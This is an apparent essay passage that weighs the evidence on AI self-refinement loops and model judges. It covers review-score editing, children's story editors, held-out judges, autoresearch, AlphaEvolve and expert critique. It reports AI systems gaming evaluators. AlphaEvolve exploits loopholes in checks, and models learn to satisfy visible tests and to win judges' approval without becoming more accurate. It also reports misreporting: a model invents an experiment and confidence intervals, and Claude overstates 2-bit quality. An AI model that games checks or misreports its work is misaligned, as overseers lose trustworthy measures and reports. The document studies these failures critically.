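The paper's headline figure is that constrained editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% also scored higher with no edits because the reviewer was so inconsistent. When it reviewed an unedited paper three times with the same prompt, the overall scores weren't all the same in 79% of cases. The real effect of editing is the difference between the first and last rows, which is small but very unlikely to be chance. The effect was larger among rejected papers, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

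Allowing the model to cheat didn't help any further. In the adversarial setting, it nearly always chose to describe additional experiments, and seldom made up evidence or changed the results. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its safety training held it back, or that the reviewer noticed when invented experiments contradicted other parts of the paper.

Nobody reread the papers, so we don't know whether they improved. Correcting the grammar can't make an experiment more sound, which suggests that the reviewer was rewarding presentation. But reorganising a confusing paper may help its readers, and a human reviewer might also have raised the score. The same model edited and reviewed the papers, and the researchers didn't test whether a different reviewer would also have scored the edited versions higher.

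### Stories that scored higher every round

A loop can produce a much smoother rise when the judge knows that it is looking at a revision. Valdivia and Burelli (2026), in *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models*, built a system for a board game in which children aged three to six choose tiles for a character, a place, an object and so on. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, writes a story from the tiles. An editor model scores and criticises it, and the writer tries again. The researchers ran this for about 1,000 combinations of tiles with five different editors, each of which scored five successive versions:

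| Editor | 1st version | 2nd version | 5th version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 82% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 79% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 81% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 81% | 86% |

The average rose at every step for every editor. It ended highest when the writer and the editor were the same model.

From the second version on, the editor's prompt included the first story, the earlier critique, and a question about whether the new story was an improvement. It also required the editor to give the overall score before any reasons. The editor might give a higher score because the story was better, because it visibly responded to the critique, or because the question suggested that it had improved, and we can't tell from the scores which of these reasons applied.

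Some of the improvement is probably real. The editors' criteria were mostly about whether the story used the chosen tiles, and a writer that has left out the black dress can easily add it. Two professional writers and one of the game's designers also informally reviewed some stories and thought the process helped. Valdivia and Burelli acknowledge that the scores measure only quality as the editors perceive it, and they plan to compare the scores with teachers' ratings.

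Two simple controls would help separate the explanations. The researchers could send the editor an unchanged story, presented as a revision, and see how much the score rises. They could also have an editor with no history score the first and fifth stories in random order. If most of the 11 to 17 point gap in the Gemma editors' scores disappeared, the loop would mainly have been improving the editors' opinion of the stories rather than the stories themselves.

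### A judge kept out of the loop

The founder can run a similar check with a *held-out judge*, a model whose verdicts don't affect the loop. It doesn't choose the winner or send comments to the author, and it judges each version in a fresh session without the history. Pan and colleagues' offline judge shows that even the same model can be useful in this role, though a strong model from another developer is better.

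A held-out judge has to be a strong model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used four judges to compare expert human writing with a model's. Qwen3.5-27B preferred the model's stories and encyclopedia articles, while the other three preferred the human ones. A held-out judge that can't detect what makes good writing better than model writing won't detect when a loop removes it.

The two judges' raw scores aren't comparable, because some models are much stricter than others. In Alexander's experiment, average scores for the same projects ranged from 55% to 78% depending on the grader. The founder should therefore compare how much each score has changed since the first draft. The numbers in this example are invented:

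| Round | Inside judge | Held-out judge | Inside gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6.0 | 5.5 | | |
| 1 | 7.1 | 6.2 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 6.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 6.6 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 6.4 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 6.1 | +3.0 | +0.6 |

The held-out score rises less than the inside score from the start. This alone isn't worrying, since selection inflates the inside score even when the revisions are real improvements. The warning sign is that in rounds 4 and 5 the inside score keeps rising while the held-out score falls. A reasonable rule is to stop after two such rounds in a row and return to the version the held-out judge scored highest, which here is the third.

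Before using the rule, she should have the held-out judge score the first draft several times. If those scores vary by 0.3, a drop of 0.2 in round 4 means little on its own, and versions 2 and 3 are effectively tied, so she could keep whichever is closer to her original. If the loop's judges only rank versions, the held-out judge can instead compare each new incumbent with the first draft, in both orders, which takes two extra calls per round.

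The held-out judge loses some of its independence once the founder uses its scores to decide when to stop. She has picked the version it scored highest, so that score is probably too high as well. Testing a panel against human readers has the same problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge's prompt matched people's labels 80% of the time on the 15 examples used to tune it, but only 52% on the full set of 54. The founder should adjust a judge's prompt on one set of pitches and test it on another.

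Hu and Tang tested a separate check by scoring the first and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. The check removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in a loop's reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. A typical real gain was about as large as the remaining error, so even a check on unused questions needs a fairly large sample to confirm a small improvement.

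### Reading the first version against the last

A model kept outside the loop can still share the mistakes of the judge inside it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the inflated approval extended beyond the judge that had provided the reward. The founder's procedure therefore ends with human readers choosing between the first draft and the final version. These differ more than neighbouring versions do, so readers have a better chance of telling them apart.

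The readers shouldn't know which version is newer, and the writer shouldn't count her own vote, because writers can be satisfied with a text that has lost their voice. If the two versions were equally good, five readers would all choose the final one by chance about 3% of the time. At least four of the five would choose it 19% of the time, so a four-to-one vote is only weak evidence that it's better.

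If the score from the judge inside the loop has risen by three points but readers split evenly between the first draft and the revision, the person running the loop has no evidence that it helped. She can keep the first draft, or ask the readers what they liked in each version and use their answers in place of the judge's comments.

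## Where a real measure of quality is still needed

If five investors disagree about whether the founder's last draft is better than her first, she can't tell whether ten rounds of revision achieved anything. Autoresearch, the loop that autoreason adapts, measures progress with an objective metric every five minutes, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### A score that stays fixed

In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a coding agent tries to improve the program that trains a small language model. The agent may edit only the file that contains the model's design and training procedure, not the one that contains the evaluation. In each experiment, the agent makes a change, trains the model for exactly five minutes and keeps the change only if the score improves. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

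The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen before. Good predictions need fewer bits:

```
bits per byte = sum of -log2(probability given to each token) / bytes in the text
```

If the text is 1,000 bytes long and encoding it with the model's predictions takes 1,200 bits, the score is 1.2 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the scale the same even if the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens.

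Because the scale is fixed, the agent can compare version 300 with version 3, and a slow decline would show up in the log. Autoreason's judges had no such scale, so the notification design could get worse while they approved nearly every change.

A training run also gives the agent new information. Until the run ends, both the agent and any judge who reads the code can only predict whether the agent's change will help.

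Most such predictions are wrong. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or about 3%. A loop that always kept the newest version would also have kept the other 680 changes. The 20 improvements made a larger model train 11% faster too, which suggests that they were not all luck. When an agent makes 700 attempts to improve the same score, some changes will raise it by chance, as happened in Hu and Tang's loops.

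Scores from different machines aren't comparable, because a faster chip does more training in five minutes. The score is also only a stand-in for how useful a finished model would be, since it measures how well a small model predicts text after a very short training run.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that tune models automatically by running many experiments. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code and learn from earlier results. Both sides can be right, since the agent writes much better changes than the random variations that AutoML often relied on, but both methods need a measured score to decide which changes to keep. Karpathy's own claim for the method also assumes a metric, since it covers "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate".

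### Searching with an evaluator

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that applies this idea to a whole population of programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidates. A language model writes variants of some of the best programs so far. The evaluator runs and scores every variant, and the high-scoring variants become the starting point for the next generation.

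On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, the system matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it 20% of the time. It also found a rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly in what they call search mode. In this mode, each program in the population is a search method, not a solution. It has a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can, and it receives that object's score. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials. A loop with model judges can't work this way, because every candidate would need several more model calls.

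The score has to reward progress as well as success. In one of the problems, the task is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The number of touching pairs doesn't change when two cylinders move closer together but still don't touch, so Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders instead, and the search became faster and more successful. The founder's true metric has the same fault as the count. A meeting with an investor is either a yes or a no, so a better pitch that still gets a no scores the same as a worse one.

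### What the score leaves out

An evaluator can contain mistakes, and a search will find them. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes instead of solving the problem. For example, some evaluators had to confirm that a function was positive everywhere but tested it only at separate points. This resembles in-context reward hacking, but someone who finds such a flaw can add more test points and rerun the old candidates, while a judge's bias toward certain phrases is much harder to correct.

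Other scores work correctly but omit something important. Willison (2026) describes two loops modelled on autoresearch that show the difference this makes. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used one to speed up Liquid, the company's software for filling in web page templates. After about 120 experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on the benchmark, and 974 existing tests guarded against changes that broke it.

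In the other case, Dan Woods had Claude run 90 experiments to make a very large language model run on a laptop. The loop measured speed carefully and reached more than 5.5 tokens a second, partly by storing much of the model at only 2 bits per number. Claude reported that the output was as good as at 4 bits, but Willison found its description of the quality tests thin. Woods later found that the 2-bit version could not call external tools properly, so he went back to 4 bits, which lowered the speed to 4.36 tokens a second.

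People also have to judge what the score should reward, even when an objective metric then scores each version without relying on anyone's opinion. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a mathematical problem in a few hours or less, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

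*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack evaluators that are cheap, clear and reliable. Without such an evaluator, the refinement loop has to rely on the model's existing knowledge, and it is unclear what another pass can add.

### The argument that revision adds no information

Tao and colleagues explain their finding that models gain little from revising, and sometimes lose, with an argument from information theory. Let X be the task together with everything the model learned in training, Y the right answer and D the model's draft. The model made D from X and some random choices, so anyone who already has X learns nothing about Y by reading D:

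```
I(Y; D | X) = 0,   so   H(Y | X, D) = H(Y | X)
```

H is the remaining uncertainty about the right answer, in bits, and I is the amount by which the draft reduces it.

Suppose the founder's investor cares about either growth or profit, and nothing in the prompt or the model's training suggests which, leaving one bit of uncertainty. The model writes a draft that leads with growth. Rereading the draft reveals nothing about the investor, so the uncertainty is still one bit even after ten rounds of drafting and critique. An email to someone who knows the investor could remove it.

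The mathematics is sound, but it proves less than it may seem to. The question "What is 83 × 97?" fully determines its answer, so H(Y | X) is zero before the model writes anything. A model can still answer 8,041 and then correct it to 8,051 on a second pass. The first answer was wrong because the model failed to work out what the question already implied, and the second pass gives it more computation to do so.

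Checking an answer can also take much less work than producing one. To find the factors of 8,051 by trial division, a model would try 22 primes before reaching 83. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication. This fits the finding by Stav and colleagues that a second pass helped recent models most on puzzles with easily verified solutions.

The experiment by Tao and colleagues raises another objection to their explanation. The people in it improved even though they received only the task and an earlier answer, which was sometimes another person's, so a lack of outside information can't fully explain why the models didn't improve. Information in the formula's sense can't be negative, so the negative gains, which come from changes in accuracy and error, show that the models made worse use of the information they had.

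They also tested the effect of a small amount of outside information. On the multiple-choice maths task, they told each model truthfully whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct answer.

| Model | Gain in accuracy over revising without the signal | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.9 points | 16.8% |
| Mistral Large | 3.5 points | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 7.4 points | 33.4% |
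| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.5 points | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 points | 41.3% |

All five models did better with the signal. DeepSeek-R1 gained least because it had few wrong answers to correct. But a model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would correct 33.3% of its mistakes, and only Claude and DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat that. Much of the benefit came from leaving right answers alone, which the models did at least 97% of the time. These older models often failed to correct an answer even when the signal showed it was wrong.

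Even when a model has an evaluator, a person can help it do better by telling it what is possible. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve an evaluator and asked it for a certain kind of point set in a q-by-q grid, with as few points as possible. Without a hint, it found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q·log q. They then told it that a set leaving out about q·√q points, a much larger number, was known to exist. AlphaEvolve quickly found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually found several that matched it.

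The argument and the reply therefore apply to different faults. A model rereading a pitch can find an arithmetic error, a contradiction or a requirement it forgot. It can't find out what a competitor charges or why the last investor said no unless someone tells it or lets it look this up.

### Programming tests with hidden answers

Competitive programming has real tests, so SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT could measure their approach there without judges. They gave four models 150 problems and allowed up to six model calls per problem. Each problem came with visible tests, whose results the models could use while revising, and hidden tests, which were used only for the final score.

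The loop that SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT call autoreason here has no judges and no merging step, unlike the one for documents. The model writes a program, analyses the problem and the reasons for any failure, and then revises four times. Critique-and-revise skips the analysis and revises five times. The third method, which they call "single pass", makes six independent attempts and counts only the best one.

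| Problems solved (%) | Visible tests, single pass | Visible tests, autoreason | Hidden tests, single pass | Hidden tests, autoreason | Hidden tests, critique and revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | 51 | 54 | 38 | 40 | 35 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 71 | 75 | 60 | 60 | 61 |
| Sonnet 4 | 79 | 85 | 59 | 64 | 58 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 87 | 73 | 77 | 74 |

With Haiku 4.5, autoreason gained four points on the visible tests and none on the hidden ones. The model had learned to satisfy the tests it could see. Even a loop with an objective metric therefore needs some tests it never uses for revision, for the same reason the founder needs a held-out judge.

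Most of the other differences are too small to trust. With Sonnet 4.6, autoreason solved 11 problems that single pass didn't, and single pass solved 5 that autoreason didn't. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 21% of the time. The one significant result (p = 0.041) covers only the 53 problems that both methods failed at first with Sonnet 4. Autoreason went on to solve 33 of these and single pass 23, which is some evidence that analysing a failure before fixing it helps. The paper's summary table wrongly attaches the same p-value to autoreason's overall five-point lead with Sonnet 4.

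The paper's other tables make that lead look even less certain, because they list Sonnet 4's single-pass score on the hidden tests as 53% and 52% instead of 59%. Even in the table that reports 59%, the scores by difficulty add up to only 82 of 150 problems, or 55%. The list of models also gives the Haiku 4.5 runs a name that normally refers to Haiku 3.5, so it isn't certain which model produced them.

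The figures for "best-of-6" are odder still. With Haiku 3.5, SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT had the model make six attempts and kept the one that passed the most visible tests. Best-of-6 solved 31% of problems on the hidden tests, against 38% for single pass, and they conclude that sampling many answers doesn't help weak models. But they had defined single pass as the best of six attempts too. If single pass was really one attempt, the result is stranger, because best-of-6 also did worse on the visible tests, at 39% against 51%, and choosing the best of six attempts by visible tests shouldn't lower that score.

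They point out that most problems had only one visible test, which makes it hard to rank the attempts. That could reduce best-of-6 to a random choice. But a random choice should do about as well as a single attempt, not much worse. A difference in the set-up or an error in the records seems more likely, so the comparison shouldn't count against sampling.

### A critic with the real data

SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT also ran the document version of autoreason on an earlier draft of their own paper, with Claude Opus 4 in every role. The model wrote the first draft without access to the experimental results. It invented an experiment and confidence intervals, and got the model names and role descriptions wrong. A critic with the real data caught all four errors in the first pass.

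This evidence comes from one document, and there is no reported comparison with a critic that reviewed the same draft without the data. Such a critic would have had little evidence to work with. An invented confidence interval can look exactly like a real one, and a panel may reward it for making the paper seem more rigorous. The missing information was in a file of results, which cost much less to supply than another panel of judges.

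Having the data doesn't guarantee that someone will check every figure against it. The loop stopped after nine passes, with every claim reportedly verified. The published paper, a later version, still contains the conflicting scores for Sonnet 4. A script that recalculated each total from the results could have caught the conflict.

### Sorting a task into parts

The founder's pitch has no overall metric, but several of its parts can have one. Before the loop begins, she can divide the task by how each question could be settled.

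| Part | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Revenue rose 40% in two pilot cities | Compare with the accounts |
| Limits | No more than 500 words | Count with a script |
| Consistency | The sum requested covers the planned costs | Recalculate, or ask a model to check |
| Understanding | A reader can tell what the company sells | Ask people who have read only the pitch |
| Decisions | An investor agrees to a meeting | Send it and count the replies |
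| Taste | The opening sounds confident, not boastful | Ask people whose taste counts |

The checks in the first three rows belong inside the loop. Failing any one of them disqualifies a version, however much the judges like it. The brief and the list of claims already contain most of the information these checks need.

For the rows on understanding and decisions, the measure is what readers do rather than how highly they rate the text. A few readers are enough to reveal a large problem. If three out of five think the company sells delivery vans when it sells scheduling software, the pitch is unclear, even if a judge scores it highly.

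Measuring decisions takes far more people. Suppose the current pitch gets a meeting 5% of the time and the founder hopes the new one will get 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, she would need roughly this many investors for each version:

```
n ≈ 7.84 · (p1·(1 - p1) + p2·(1 - p2)) / (p1 - p2)²
  = 7.84 · (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430
```

She doesn't have 860 investors to write to. A shop with 50,000 newsletter subscribers could run the same test on two subject lines in an afternoon. So the same kind of writing can have an objective metric in one setting but not another, depending on how many readers there are and how soon they respond. Such a metric can also leave something out, as the laptop experiment did. If the shop counted only clicks, a subject line that promises a refund would score well despite drawing many complaints.

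Some judgments of quality still depend on taste. In mathematics, according to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, a discovery made with AI needs either a computer-checkable proof or an expert to certify that it is correct. An expert can also judge a pitch, but with less authority, because two experienced investors can disagree about the same opening without either being wrong. The founder has to decide whose taste counts, which is mainly the investor's for a pitch but may be only her own for a personal essay.

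### Experts who criticise and models that revise

Experts' time is expensive, so it makes sense to have them criticize drafts and let a model do the rewriting. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, a Microsoft study, tested this on short business reports about companies. In the study, 411 finance professionals compared three model-written reports at a time, picked the best, and wrote what they liked and what they would change. Each comparison took less than five minutes, while the study estimates that an expert would need two to four hours to write such a report from scratch.

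A model then revised the reports twice, once using the experts' written comments and once using only their votes, from which it had to infer why the winner had won. For 50 of the questions, another 100 professionals rated the winning original and its two revisions without knowing which was which. The originals averaged 6.87 out of 10, the revisions based on comments 7.33, and those based on votes 7.29. Both gains were statistically significant, but the difference between the two revisions was not.

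This is better evidence than exists for most of the loops above, because people in the relevant profession did the rating. But the study did not include a version that a model revised without the experts' help. Since votes worked about as well as detailed comments, much of the improvement may have come from the model's own idea of a good report. It added tables and summaries to most of the reports, and such features are easy to notice in a side-by-side comparison.

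Many reports were also rated lower after revision, which the averages don't show. The original had the highest average rating on 18 of the 50 questions, compared with 22 for the revision based on comments and 10 for the one based on votes. The weakest originals gained up to 4 points, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 on average. Some of that pattern is regression to the mean. With about ten ratings per report, chance had probably raised an original's score of 9.5 a little, so even an equally good revision would tend to score lower. But the researchers also saw strong reports get worse when restructuring made them less specific.

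The two kinds of revision had different strengths. In one case, the model given only votes cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the model given comments kept much of the irrelevant material. A list of requested improvements may encourage a model to add material, as a critic's list of faults does.

The study recommends its method for judging how useful and readable a report is, but warns against relying on it for precise facts or figures without a further check. An expert who reads a report for five minutes can judge whether a profit margin appears in a helpful place, but not necessarily whether it is correct. Similarly, the founder could ask an investor to choose between three pitches and explain the choice, but check the revenue figure herself.

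### Criticism as a reward in training

Developers also use model criticism to train models on tasks without a right answer. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, learned partly from problems with checkable answers and partly from what its developers call a self-critique rubric reward. The model writes several responses to an open request and then compares them in pairs using a set of rubrics. Training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Some rubrics describe general qualities such as clarity, while others forbid tricks that might please a judge, such as opening with praise for the user's question.

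Little would keep the critic accurate if it were trained only on its own judgements. Moonshot AI therefore kept updating it with results from problems that had checkable answers, in the hope that training on code and maths would also help it judge other work more accurately. This may work for skills that both kinds of task require, such as noticing a contradiction. It is less clear why training on equations would help a critic choose between two opening lines. The developers also warn that their rubrics may favour confident answers even where doubt would be appropriate.

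A critic's mistakes matter more in training than in a refinement loop. A phrase the founder's judges overrate spoils only one pitch, but a model trained with a critic that overrates it may use it with everyone. Training did teach the small models to win a judge's approval without becoming more accurate, and the researchers could detect this only because the questions had known answers.

### How much the missing metric matters

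Researchers disagree about how quickly AI will change work outside mathematics and programming. Google DeepMind believes that AlphaEvolve could transform fields such as drug discovery and materials science, for problems whose solutions can be written as algorithms and checked by a program. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also consider advanced AI transformative, but they expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects on society more than the pace of progress in capabilities.

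They contrast this with the view they find among many AI chief executives that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks. The founder's loop has such a bottleneck. A model can write 50 pitches in an hour, but investors may take weeks to answer one, and a better model doesn't make them answer faster.

Models can also improve at open-ended work while improving more at checkable work. Suppose their scores rise from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 30% to 50% on open-ended ones. The gap between the two has then grown from 10 points to 40. Real figures would be difficult to obtain because someone first has to score the open-ended tasks. If model judges do the scoring, a rise may partly reflect models learning to write what judges like, and if people do it, the results depend on which people are chosen.

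Some kinds of taste, such as taste in choosing experiments, are easier to measure. Researchers could ask models and experienced people to choose experiments for the same problem, have one agent run them all, and compare how much progress each set of choices made with the same computing power. If the models' choices led to more progress, that would suggest the models have some sense of what is worth trying.

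Such a test would be less informative for a pitch or an essay, because nobody has a similar measure of the taste needed to choose one opening line over another. Models may well be improving at that. One way to find out would be to give the founder's brief to several generations of models and have investors compare the pitches without knowing which model wrote each one.
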